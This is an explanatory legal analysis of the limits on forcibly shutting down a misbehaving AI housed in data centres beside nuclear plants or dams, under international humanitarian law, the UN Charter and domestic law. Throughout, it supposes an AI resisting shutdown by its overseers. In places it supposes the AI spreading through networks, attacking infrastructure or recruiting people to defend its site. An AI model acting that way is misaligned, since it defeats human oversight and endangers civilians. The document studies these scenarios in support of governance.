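# Legal and Practical Limits on Disabling AI Systems Sited at Nuclear Plants and Dams

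## Why an AI beside a reactor or dam is hard to switch off

Companies put some AI data centres next to nuclear power stations or large dams because these produce a lot of steady electricity. A data centre at or next to a power station, usually with a direct supply from it, is called a co-located data centre. A misbehaving AI is one that acts against the instructions of the people responsible for it, in a way they want to stop. Using force against a co-located data centre to stop such an AI could damage the power station, and a damaged reactor or dam can release radioactive material or floodwater over a wide area. The laws of armed conflict restrict attacks on these installations for that reason. The physics of reactors and dams also rules out some measures that would be harmless elsewhere.

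### The usual premise

Work on AI safety often treats data centres as the easy case for shutting down AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is "relatively technically straightforward". They are unsure whether an AI that has spread across personal computers could be shut down at all, and for that case they can only suggest research topics, such as switching off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, or using cyber weapons. The measures they list include gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, and they see no technological hurdle to data-centre controls such as kill-switches for the chips.

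In principle, an AI in a data centre can be stopped without destroying anything. The data centre has an address, a power feed, a cooling plant and a limited number of network cables. Without power, the AI stops at once. Without cooling, the machines overheat and shut themselves down. Without a network, the AI may go on computing but can no longer reach anything outside. Stopping an AI in one of these ways is called disconnection, and some law already assumes that it will work. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires mechanisms for safe deactivation, but calls the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable.

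But the word "technically" in the claim leaves open whether anyone with authority can reach the switch, and what happens if nobody can. On an ordinary industrial estate, police can break down the door, engineers can dig up the cable, and as a last resort an air force can destroy the building. Beside a reactor, each of these methods could do more harm than the AI, but Barnett and colleagues do not discuss what might be next to the building. Even switching off part of the grid, which they mention for the harder case, would cut off electricity that any nuclear plant in the area uses for cooling.

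How much of the premise survives depends on who controls the site, and four cases cover most of the possibilities:

- Cooperative operator: the companies that run the data centre and the power station also want the AI stopped, so the task is mainly one of engineering.
- Held site: people who refuse to stop the AI have control of the premises, perhaps an armed group, perhaps some of the staff.
- Foreign host: the data centre stands in another country, whose government (the host state) will not or cannot act, and the two countries are at peace.
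- Wartime enemy: the host state is at war with the state that wants the AI stopped.

The premise was plainly written with something like the cooperative operator in mind, but the foreign host is also plausible. The plans that Barnett and colleagues compare include one by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which states deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage.

### How the sites are wired, and where they are

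A power station normally sends its output through transformers to a switchyard, a fenced area of circuit breakers and conductors where the high-voltage lines begin. A neighbouring data centre can have its own cable from the station that bypasses the public grid, which the industry calls "behind-the-meter" supply. Alternatively, the station can sell its output into the grid and a utility can deliver power to the data centre, which is "front-of-the-meter" supply. Hydroelectric dams offer the same choice, since their generators also feed a switchyard. The wiring determines whose help someone needs to cut the power. The breaker on a direct cable may well belong to the power station, while a utility supplying the data centre through the grid may be able to open a breaker outside the station's fence.

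Susquehanna, a two-reactor, 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, became the best-known American example in 2024. Its main owner developed a data centre campus next to the plant and made a deal with Amazon in March of that year, according to Talen Energy's *Powering Data*. The campus was planned for 960 megawatts and connected directly to the plant. Later in 2024, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, rejected a proposal to let more power flow directly, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. The companies then redesigned the deal. Power Magazine reported that the plant would keep supplying the campus with 300 megawatts directly until a refuelling outage in spring 2026, after which PPL Electric Utilities would deliver the power over the grid.

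According to Talen Energy's report for the first half of 2026, that outage ran from March 23 to May 4. The changeover may not have happened during the outage, so the direct cable may still be in use. Either way, the buildings remain on the campus next to Susquehanna. Talen Energy's annual report for 2025 describes power deliveries for operations there, rising to full volume by 2032 at the latest. The company says these operations support AI and cloud computing.

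Russia has an older example near the Kalinin nuclear plant, north-west of Moscow. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, dates a data centre there to 2018 and says the plant supplies its power (*Digital Era of Nuclear Energy*, 2025). Data Center Map's directory entry, *Rostelecom Udomlya DC3*, lists a facility there that opened in July 2019, with a design capacity of 4,000 racks. The two dates may refer to different stages of one project. A second site at Kalinin has room for up to 30 shipping containers of computers, each using up to a megawatt. Two cable lines run from the plant's own distribution equipment to an 80-megawatt substation, which feeds the containers (Rosatom, 2020).

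Kalinin is evidence that the siting is practical, but neither of these Rosatom texts mentions AI customers there, so it is not evidence that a powerful AI runs at the plant. Rosatom wants to repeat the arrangement. By December 2025 it was offering foreign and domestic clients data centres as part of a nuclear plant's design. It was also operating five data centres with a total capacity of more than 93 megawatts, though it did not say how many of them stand at reactors. In 2020 it advertised the security of its sites as protection for customers' equipment. At a held site, the same fences and guard posts would protect the AI from the people trying to stop it.

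Dams have attracted data centres too, although it is harder to establish that the dams power them directly. Google has run data centres since 2006 at The Dalles in Oregon, a few kilometres downstream of a large hydroelectric dam on the Columbia River, but it gets its power through the local utility. In China, the state company that operates the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze has built a data centre close to the dam, at Dongyuemiao, and promotes it as a user of hydropower. It is less clear how the data centre is electrically connected to the dam, or whether it runs large AI models in late 2026.

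Many nuclear deals by technology companies do not place AI systems beside reactors. In October 2026 Amazon agreed to buy power for 20 years from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, as World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026) reported, but a contract of that type can supply computers far away. Still, the pressure to build close to large power stations is growing. Salon's *AI data center push is fueling new nuclear threat*, a commentary from May 2026, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that electricity demand from data centres rose 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole. Government policy can add to this pressure, as with a 2025 US order that favours pairing AI data centres with new reactors.

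### What a reactor needs after it stops

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. Operators can end the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off energy as they decay. This decay heat can melt the fuel if water stops carrying it away. Used fuel in the plant's storage pools also needs cooling for years after it leaves the reactor.

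In most plants now running, electric pumps keep that water moving. A plant that has shut down no longer makes its own electricity, so it runs its cooling and safety systems on off-site power, meaning electricity from the outside grid. If the grid connection fails, diesel generators take over, and batteries keep instruments and some valves working for several hours. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and a tsunami then flooded most of the diesel generators. The three operating reactors had shut down automatically, as designed, but their cores melted over the following days.

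An attacker can cause a release of radioactivity without hitting a reactor. The switchyard, incoming power lines, diesel fuel and cooling-water intake all lie outside the thick concrete containment, and losing several of them at once for long enough can cause a release. A co-located data centre may stand close to this equipment, and one with a direct cable is connected to part of it. Shutting the reactor down first to cut off the AI's power would not make the site safe, because the plant would lose its own source of electricity while the fuel was still hot, and cooling would then depend on the grid and the diesels.

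### What a dam failure does

A dam is dangerous because of the weight and height of the water it stores. A breach releases that water as a flood wave that can reach the nearest settlements within minutes and towns further down the valley within hours, sometimes before a warning does. In ordinary conditions a dam needs no power to hold back its reservoir, so losing power is less dangerous than at a reactor. But during high inflows the operators need working gates and spillways, because water that runs over the top can wash away an earth dam.

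The worst known dam failure happened in Henan, China, in August 1975, when a typhoon overwhelmed the Banqiao dam and dozens of smaller ones. About 26,000 people drowned, according to official figures, and estimates that include deaths from the hunger and disease that followed exceed 150,000. At many hydroelectric dams, the generators and transformers are inside the dam wall or at its foot, so a strike meant only to cut power to a nearby data centre could land very close to the wall.

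### The laws of armed conflict in outline

The laws of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) regulate how the parties to a war may fight. They apply only where an armed conflict exists, so they do not automatically govern all four cases. They define an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence.

The rules come from treaties and custom. Nearly every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Two Additional Protocols were added in 1977, Protocol I for wars between states and Protocol II for certain civil wars. Both give special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, and use the term "dangerous forces" for the water and radioactivity these sites contain. The United States, Israel, Iran and India are among the states that have not joined Protocol I. They are still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that arise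 from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law.

Attackers may aim only at military objectives and enemy fighters. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. An arms factory normally passes this test, unlike a school. A data centre that picks targets for an army could also pass, but a data centre does not become a military objective just because its AI is disobedient or dangerous.

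An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. There is no fixed ratio, and the test is what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not what actually happened. If the target is next to a reactor or below a dam, the expected harm includes harm from any radioactive material or water the attack might release.

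Both sides must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Attackers have to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give warning where circumstances permit. Defenders have to keep military objectives away from the civilian population where they can. For a data centre beside a reactor or dam, the duty to choose methods carefully would favour opening a circuit breaker over dropping a bomb whenever attackers can reach the breaker and opening it would achieve the same result.

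Very little has been published on misbehaving AI at nuclear plants or dams. Barnett and colleagues discuss shutdown but not what surrounds the AI. Druzin and colleagues discuss international law and why people could not simply unplug a very capable AI, but their question is whether states have a duty to regulate AI as a threat to human survival. The Salon commentary argues that AI's demand for electricity encourages countries to build nuclear plants, which wars are turning into targets, but it does not consider disabling the AI itself. Most legal conclusions about disabling an AI at such a site therefore extend general rules that states wrote for very different targets.

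## Which body of law applies to stopping the AI

The special protection of reactors and dams belongs to the laws of armed conflict, which mostly do not apply in peacetime. A government that wants to stop an AI on its own soil in peacetime must follow domestic law and human rights law. If the AI runs abroad, the first obstacle is the United Nations Charter, which bans force between states.

| Case | Governing law | What can make force lawful |
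|---|---|---|
| Cooperative operator | Domestic nuclear, emergency and policing law; the human right to life | A threat to life that milder measures cannot meet |
| Held site | The same, unless the fighting reaches the threshold of a civil war | The same; above the threshold, the rules for civil wars |
| Foreign host | The UN Charter | The host state's consent, a Security Council mandate, or self-defence |
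| Wartime enemy | The laws of armed conflict in full | A military objective, subject to the proportionality rule and precautions |

### On the state's own soil

When the operator cooperates, the state has legal authority over everyone involved. Nuclear law governs the plant, whose licence sets conditions for backup power and safe operation, and the regulator can order the reactor to shut down. But the licence does not cover the customer's computers. Unless the data centre's owner agreed to stop the AI, the state would normally need another legal basis for stopping it, such as a court order or emergency powers.

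Human rights law binds the state throughout. According to HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, it protects people against state actions involving AI in peacetime, while humanitarian law does so in armed conflict. The right to life also requires states to protect people from dangerous industries. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip, because officials had known of the danger and done too little about it. By the same reasoning, a European government that stopped an AI by cutting power to a reactor's cooling pumps would be responsible if people were exposed to radiation as a result.

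The same law applies at first to a held site. If the managers of a data centre ignore an order to shut down, the state can arrest them, but their refusal is not an armed conflict, however dangerous the AI may be. Guards who shoot at the police are committing a crime. The police may use lethal force only where protecting life strictly requires it, and judges examine the planning of an operation as well as the shooting. In the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas that Russian forces used to subdue the hostage-takers. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly. A comparable plan for a reactor would include backup cooling and the evacuation of nearby towns.

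### When a held site becomes a civil war

The law changes if the stand-off turns into an armed conflict. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* (Radin and Coats, 2016) sets out the usual test, from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's 1995 *Tadić* decision. The test requires "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups. Lawyers split this into two conditions, intensity and organisation.

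Courts judge intensity by signs such as the seriousness and spread of the clashes, the weapons used, the number of casualties, the extent of destruction and the flight of civilians. They judge organisation by a group's command structure, its ability to carry out operations, its logistics, its discipline and whether someone can speak for the whole group. No single sign is required. A few dozen armed people inside one data centre, with police around the fence, would probably fail the intensity test and perhaps the organisation test too.

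The law is less clear on how long the violence must last. In 1989, 42 armed people attacked the La Tablada barracks near Buenos Aires and fought the Argentine army for about 30 hours. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights later decided that this had been an armed conflict. Radin and Coats cite that decision for the view that a short but grave clash can be enough, and contrast it with rulings in which the International Criminal Court looked for a group able to sustain operations over a prolonged period. A well-armed group at a reactor might meet the Commission's standard. Because intensity includes violence by both sides, sending in the army would also strengthen the case that an armed conflict existed.

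Governments have a reason to favour classifying a conflict as a civil war. In a civil war, a state may target members of an organised armed group because of their membership, without showing that each one poses an immediate threat. According to Radin and Coats, some states have come to see the law of civil wars as giving them more freedom of action than peacetime law does.

Protocol II has a higher threshold. The group must be under responsible command and control enough territory to carry out sustained and concerted operations and apply the Protocol's rules. It must also be fighting a state that has joined the treaty, which the United States, India and Israel, among others, have not. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022) that Article 15, which gives dams and nuclear power stations special protection, does not apply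 if a group temporarily occupies a dam but controls no wider territory. The same reasoning applies to a group that seizes only a reactor site. Article 15 would therefore not apply at the typical seized site, leaving customary law or, if the violence does not amount to an armed conflict, the stricter rules for police.

### Could the AI itself be a party?

So far the party to the conflict has been a group of people. If an AI with no human group behind it directed drones and robots against a government, the government might want to treat the AI as the enemy party. Radin and Coats discuss a related problem, human groups that use autonomous weapons to do their fighting, and much of their reasoning can be extended to the AI itself.

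Some arguments support treating the AI as a party to an armed conflict. The tests for organisation are flexible and don't require a group to resemble an army. A large system of AI agents could coordinate operations, manage its supplies and speak with one voice, perhaps better than many militias. A group must be able to obey the laws of armed conflict but does not have to actually obey them, and an AI that disobeys its owners may still be capable of following rules about civilians. The purpose of the threshold for armed conflict also offers some support. Radin and Coats imagine a group that machines have allowed to shrink to five people, and consider the argument that the law should still apply because the violence is still more than ordinary policing can handle. That argument rests on the violence rather than the number of people, so it would seem to apply even to a group with no people in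 it.

But Radin and Coats also doubt that the drafters would have accepted five people as a party. One purpose of the organisation test is to exclude individual and private violence, and it is hard to say whether a thousand copies of one AI are a collective or a single actor. Lewis argues in a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI that international law assumes its legal agents are human. An AI cannot stand trial for war crimes, and the rules on prisoners and the wounded make little sense for it. States have always worried about giving rebels legitimacy, and they are unlikely to be more willing to give it to software.

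Intensity is also hard to judge. Courts have counted both casualties and destroyed property without ranking them, but Radin and Coats ask whether the two should carry equal weight when machines fight machines. If so, a battle between replaceable drones could trigger a body of law that permits killing people for belonging to a group. If human life counts for more, even heavy destruction might not trigger it.

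The case against applying the laws of armed conflict seems clearly stronger for an AI at a power station. An AI that keeps computing after its overseers tell it to stop is not committing armed violence, and it does not control territory in the sense of Protocol II. If it persuades or pays people to defend the building, those people may form an armed group, with the AI as their adviser or equipment. But Radin and Coats argue that a group can lose its status as an armed group if it relies heavily on weapons it cannot control, because it lacks the structure to make its side obey the law. Even if the fighting were just as dangerous, people who left the defence of the site to an AI they could not direct might therefore fall outside the laws of armed conflict.

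### Crossing a border

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. *Attacking Big Data* (Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, Lieber Institute, 2024) lists three exceptions: consent from the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

If the host state is willing to stop the AI but lacks the means, consent could solve the problem. The state could invite foreign engineers or even soldiers, and the case would then be much like one with a cooperative operator or a held site. The Security Council is less promising because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The co-located data centres at Susquehanna and Kalinin are in the United States and Russia, and the one near the Three Gorges dam is in China, so all three host states have a veto.

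A treaty among other states could not authorize an attack on a country that has not joined it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites a proposal for an international agreement against dangerous AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" even in a country outside the agreement. That country would not have consented to the agreement, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The airstrike would still need a Security Council mandate or a valid claim of self-defence.

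Some measures may stay below the level of force. Corn and Jensen conclude that a carefully designed cyber operation to sabotage China's AI development, for example by corrupting training data, need not violate the ban on force. It could still breach the separate rule against intervention, which forbids coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide. They do not discuss cutting off power. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) found that every state that had addressed the question judged cyber operations by their consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) writes that a growing number of states accept that disabling computers without physical damage can count as force if the effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack.

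A nearby reactor makes it harder to keep an operation below the threshold of force. Buchan argues that a state is responsible for the forcible effects of its operation if it could reasonably have expected them at the outset, even if it did not intend them. By that standard, a remote command that opens only the data centre's breaker might not be force. A command that could foreseeably black out the plant's switchyard, and did lead to a release of radioactivity, almost certainly would be.

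### Could the AI's acts be an armed attack?

Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, which for most states means something graver than the least serious use of force. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that a rival's development of AI would qualify, even as an imminent attack. The same must be true of an AI that refuses to shut down, even if its overseers are right to fear what it might do later.

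If the AI acts across a border, whether its actions amount to an armed attack depends on the harm they cause. Large-scale death or physical destruction would qualify. Schmitt and Pakkam report that Ireland, Italy and Singapore would also include some serious failures of critical infrastructure. Singapore's example is a sustained, long-term outage. Only France has openly stated that economic damage alone could be enough. Several smaller operations can add up to one armed attack if the same actor, or actors working together, carried them out. An AI that shut down another country's power grid for weeks could therefore meet the threshold even if it fired no weapons.

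A state may sometimes use force in self-defence before it is attacked, but it must show that an attack is imminent. The older test, from a dispute over a British raid into the United States in 1837, allows force only against an instant and overwhelming danger. Australia and the United States take a wider view, in which a state may act at its last opportunity to defend itself effectively if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking. The African Union's common position leans towards rejecting anticipatory self-defence, at least for cyber operations. It would be hard to prove that an AI is clearly committed to attacking, because its overseers may not know what it will do.

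The next step is to identify the attacker. This is fairly simple if a state's own military runs the AI. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that the acts of a state's organs are the acts of the state, whatever carried out the individual operation. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points out that evidence of intention may not exist once AI is part of the decision. This is one reason to judge by effects and foreseeability. A host state could not escape responsibility just by saying that its military AI had disobeyed.

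It is much harder to hold a state responsible for an AI that a private company runs, because the state must have had "effective control" of the operation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the International Court of Justice has applied this test strictly. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the Court held that even financing and equipping a force, choosing its targets and planning its operations were not enough. A state that only supplies a data centre with electricity from its own reactor is far less involved.

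The remaining case is an attack for which no state is responsible. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, argues that an armed attack is a factual event whoever commits it, so a state may defend itself against attackers with no state behind them. He writes about groups like Hamas, but his argument does not depend on the attacker being human. The opposing view, which the International Court of Justice has twice suggested, is that self-defence applies only between states. Brazil adds that attribution in cyberspace is so difficult that other states might be unable to check whether a claim of self-defence was genuine. This is a particular problem with AI, because a government could blame a rogue system abroad and keep the evidence secret.

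### "Unwilling or unable"

Even states that accept self-defence against non-state attackers disagree about where they may exercise it. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a victim state may use force on another country's territory, without its consent, if that country will not or cannot stop an armed group operating from there. The United States is the doctrine's most prominent supporter. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) discusses the doctrine in connection with AI and calls this reading of self-defence controversial. The foreign host case fits the doctrine's wording almost exactly, but that alone does not show that the doctrine applies.

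The "unwilling or unable" doctrine permits fewer strikes than its name suggests. On September 9, 2025, Israel bombed a compound in Doha, Qatar, where senior Hamas leaders were taking part in ceasefire talks. The strike killed five lower-ranking Hamas affiliates and a member of Qatar's security forces, but apparently none of the intended targets. The Security Council condemned it, with American support. Schmitt has defended the doctrine for more than two decades, but he concluded in Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar* that the strike was unlawful. Qatar was plainly able to act against Hamas, and on the public record Israel had made no recent demand that it do so. A victim state must normally ask the host state to act before using force there, unless asking would ruin its chance of defending itself.

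Schmitt also requires an organised armed group, an armed attack that is under way or imminent, and force that is necessary and no greater than the defence requires. The target must be a military objective with a direct link to the attack. An AI acting alone would probably not count as an organised armed group, for the reasons that make it a doubtful party to a conflict. An AI that had attacked nobody would not meet the armed-attack condition. The foreign state would also have to demand that the host state stop the AI first, because bombing would be unnecessary if the host could do so by opening a breaker.

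In Schmitt's view, force against an armed group on a state's territory is not necessarily force against that state, but bombing the state's air defences to reach the group would be. By that logic, a strike on the switchyard at Kalinin would be force against Russia, because the plant belongs to Russia's state nuclear corporation, and the doctrine would not cover the strike.

Critics object to the doctrine itself. Many states hold that entering another country's territory without consent violates its sovereignty, whatever the armed group there has done. Adil Haque, one of several scholars who argue against the doctrine, describes states as "all over the map" on it. Stahn, in *Save in the Common Interest*, accepts that the wording of Article 51 leaves room for self-defence against non-state attackers, but treats the extension to "unable or unwilling" states as part of a legal hegemony that needs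 to be challenged. Tsagourias rejects the doctrine because he thinks a state under attack has the right to defend itself whether or not the host is at fault, and that lawful self-defence excuses incidental violations of the host's sovereignty.

None of these positions permits a strike against a misbehaving AI that has not caused harm on the scale of an armed attack. Some governments might still invoke the separate plea of necessity, claiming that extreme danger excuses a strike.

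### What officials did when they did not know who was attacking

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how experts and officials respond when the attacker might be an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the heads of the main departments. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

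The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories.

Participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They said they would treat an attack by China as an act of war and act to deter further Chinese action around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They considered these plans mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. The applicable law also depends on the attacker. An attack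 by China would permit self-defence against China. An attack by terrorists would raise the dispute over whether a state may use force against them in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. An attack by an AI with nobody behind it has no settled legal category.

Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for rules of engagement for such threats and a better understanding of the goals a rogue AI might have.

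The exercise is reasonable evidence that uncertainty about the attacker would push a government toward incompatible responses, since this happened in all four groups. It is weaker evidence about what to do at a single site, because the AI in the scenario had already escaped into networks everywhere. Smith and colleagues also told participants in the second turn that the AI was responsible, whereas a real government might have to choose a response before it knew who was. In that case, isolating a data centre is attractive legally as well as practically, because a government can do it on its own soil under domestic law without first deciding who the enemy is.

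### War between states

If the host state is already at war with the state that wants the AI stopped, the laws of armed conflict apply in full. They apply equally to the side that started the war and the side defending itself, as Just Security notes in an analysis of Iranian attacks on data centres. On March 1, 2026, drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The attacks showed that armies see such buildings as targets, though nobody was trying to stop a misbehaving AI there.

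The legal threshold for war between states is much lower than for civil war. Radin and Coats report that, on the prevailing view, any use of armed force between states meets it, whatever the reason or intensity, though a minority disagrees. An airstrike on a foreign host's data centre would therefore usually start an armed conflict by itself. The strike could breach the Charter, and the attacking state would still have to follow the laws of armed conflict in carrying it out.

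Article 56 of Protocol I, which gives special protection to dams and nuclear plants, applies as treaty law only when both sides have joined the Protocol. Russia and China have joined, but the United States has not, so customary law, including the proportionality rule, would govern an American strike beside a Russian reactor.

It is also unclear whether Article 56 covers every cyber operation, because it restricts only attacks. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of international law in cyberspace, disagreed about whether disabling a system without physical damage is an attack. If it is not, a cyber operation that only switched off the data centre would fall outside Article 56, though the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians would still apply.

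## The special protection of dams and nuclear power stations

In a war between states that have joined Protocol I, attackers near a reactor or dam must follow a stricter rule than proportionality. Article 56(1) bans attacks on "dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations" if an attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe losses among civilians. The ban applies even if the installation is a military objective. It also covers other military objectives "at or in the vicinity" of the installation, so it could protect a co-located data centre.

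The proportionality rule allows a large enough military advantage to justify civilian deaths, but Article 56(1) does not. Schmitt, in his Lieber Institute article on dams, calls the Article 56(1) standard absolute, whereas proportionality is relative. Zeith and Giorgou, legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), read Article 56(1) the same way in *Dangerous forces*. The ICRC wrote the first draft of the Protocol. Article 56 does, though, have narrow exceptions for installations that directly support military operations.

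In Völkerrechtsblog's *How Are Nuclear Power Plants Protected by Law During War?* (2022), Anne Dienelt of the University of Hamburg writes that even a nuclear plant can be a lawful target, under certain circumstances, if the military advantage outweighs the danger and damage. That describes the proportionality rule better than Article 56(1), which contains no such balancing test.

### What the words cover

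The list of specially protected installations is closed. Several states tried to add others, such as oil storage facilities, but failed. An attack that might release toxic gas from a chemical factory therefore falls under the ordinary rules, although the ICRC recommends that states treat chemical plants and refineries like dams and reactors.

The phrase "even where these objects are military objectives" matters because Article 52 already forbids attacks on civilian objects. Article 56 therefore adds protection only when the target, whether a dam, a nuclear power station or a data centre beside one, is a military objective. If a data centre is a military objective, for instance because its AI plans air raids, a nearby reactor can make an otherwise lawful attack on it unlawful.

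Article 56 covers only attacks, so a state may still breach its own dam to flood an enemy's path, as Schmitt notes. Dienelt points out that Article 54, which protects things civilians need to survive, also forbids "rendering useless", but Article 56 has no such wording. She suggests that a covert operation might lawfully shut down a plant while keeping its reactors sufficiently cooled. If that is right, disconnecting a nearby AI system without violence should also be lawful under Article 56.

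#### "May cause"

The proportionality rule concerns harm an attacker expects, whereas Article 56 applies if an attack "may cause" a release. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the conference that adopted the Protocol, write in their commentary that the drafters chose "may" over "is likely" so that the ban would apply wherever a release is "objectively foreseeable", even if improbable. Schmitt concludes that the threshold is lower than for proportionality but a bare possibility is not enough.

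Zeith and Giorgou also use the test of foreseeability, but they put the burden on the attacker. In their view, attackers must assume that striking a plant, or anything near it, carries a significant risk of a release with severe losses, and must hold back unless they can establish that the attack will not have those consequences.

The two readings could lead to different decisions about attacking a data centre. Suppose an air force plans to use a precise weapon against one a kilometre from a reactor, with a small chance that the weapon will stray into the plant's switchyard. On Schmitt's reading, the commander might argue that a radioactive release is too remote, since the plant has diesel generators. On the ICRC advisers' reading, the commander would need to know that the generators work and that staff can reach them. The advisers' checklist includes the plant's physical condition, safety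 systems and staffing, and whether its off-site power is secure.

An attacker will rarely know all of that about an enemy's plant, so this reading nearly bans bombing anything near a working reactor. The drafting history fits Schmitt's reading somewhat better, because a duty to rule out a release is stricter than a ban that applies only when a release is foreseeable. At a damaged or understaffed plant, though, a release is easy to foresee, so the two readings would usually lead to the same result.

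#### "Severe losses"

The ICRC's 1987 commentary explains "severe" as "important" or "heavy", which Schmitt does not find particularly useful. More helpfully, the commentary also lists some relevant factors: how close people live to the installation, population density, and terrain.

The losses have to result from the release itself. If a bomb kills a data centre's night shift and leaves the reactor undamaged, those deaths count under the proportionality rule but not under Article 56. Schmitt also argues that damage to property doesn't count, because the article mentions the civilian population but not civilian objects, so a flood that destroyed thousands of evacuated houses would not be enough by itself.

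Zeith and Giorgou take a wider view of the losses, including fatal illnesses that appear months or years after exposure and deaths from contaminated food and water. They also consider damage to farmland, because people may starve or fall ill if the land can no longer support them. This makes a big difference for reactors. The release at Fukushima Daiichi caused no deaths from acute radiation sickness, so if only early deaths counted, an attack with similar results might not cause "severe losses". Zeith and Giorgou have the better argument, because the text does not require losses to be immediate and attackers can foresee later illness.

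#### "At or in the vicinity"

The Protocol does not define "vicinity" by distance. The data centre campus at Susquehanna is right beside the plant and would meet any sensible definition. Google's site at The Dalles, a few kilometres downstream of the dam, is a less clear case. The definition may not matter much there, because Article 56 protects a nearby site only if attacking it could cause a release, and an ordinary bomb on a building that far away would not breach a large concrete dam.

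Distance alone is a poor measure of the risk to a reactor, because a strike on a data centre's power cable could damage equipment that also serves the plant's cooling. The attacker would have to trace the electrical connections between the data centre and the plant, as well as estimate how far the blast would reach.

#### When a breach is a crime

An attack can violate Article 56 without being a war crime. Under Article 85(3)(c), a violation is a "grave breach", the Protocol's term for its most serious offences, only if the attacker knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian death, injury or damage. This is narrower than Schmitt's description of a violation as a grave breach. Deciding whether harm is excessive means weighing it against military advantage, which Article 56(1) does not require. A Lawfare analysis of the Kakhovka dam's destruction in Ukraine therefore describes the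 crime as analogous to the rule but not identical. A pilot who bombs a data centre beside a reactor and happens to cause no serious harm may have broken the rule without committing this crime.

### The dam raids before 1977

Armies have often used water as a weapon. The traditional laws of war allowed them to destroy dams and dykes to stop an enemy's advance, according to Crimes of War's *Dangerous Forces*.

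In May 1943 British bombers breached the Möhne and Eder dams in Germany to deprive the Ruhr's arms industry of water and power. By Schmitt's figure, the floods killed about 1,300 people, many of them foreign forced labourers. He considers these losses undeniably severe. Under the proportionality rule, a commander could have argued that the damage to arms production justified the deaths. Article 56 would have ruled out that argument, because the raids were meant to release the water and the dams were serving only their normal function.

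The Hwachon dam in Korea is a harder case. In 1951 North Korea could have opened its gates to flood the valley below and block the advance of United Nations (UN) forces. It could also have closed them to lower the river, so that its troops could cross and attack the UN forces' flanks. US Navy aircraft struck the dam and broke some of the gates. The dam was plainly a military objective, and a rule giving every dam complete immunity would have left the UN forces exposed to both dangers.

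A third raid more closely resembles an attack on a data centre's power supply. In June 1952 American aircraft bombed the generating station at the Sui-ho dam, on the border between North Korea and China, but did not breach the dam. Article 56(1) would forbid a similar raid today only if the attackers could foresee a release of water and severe civilian losses, as they often could when the generators are close to the dam wall.

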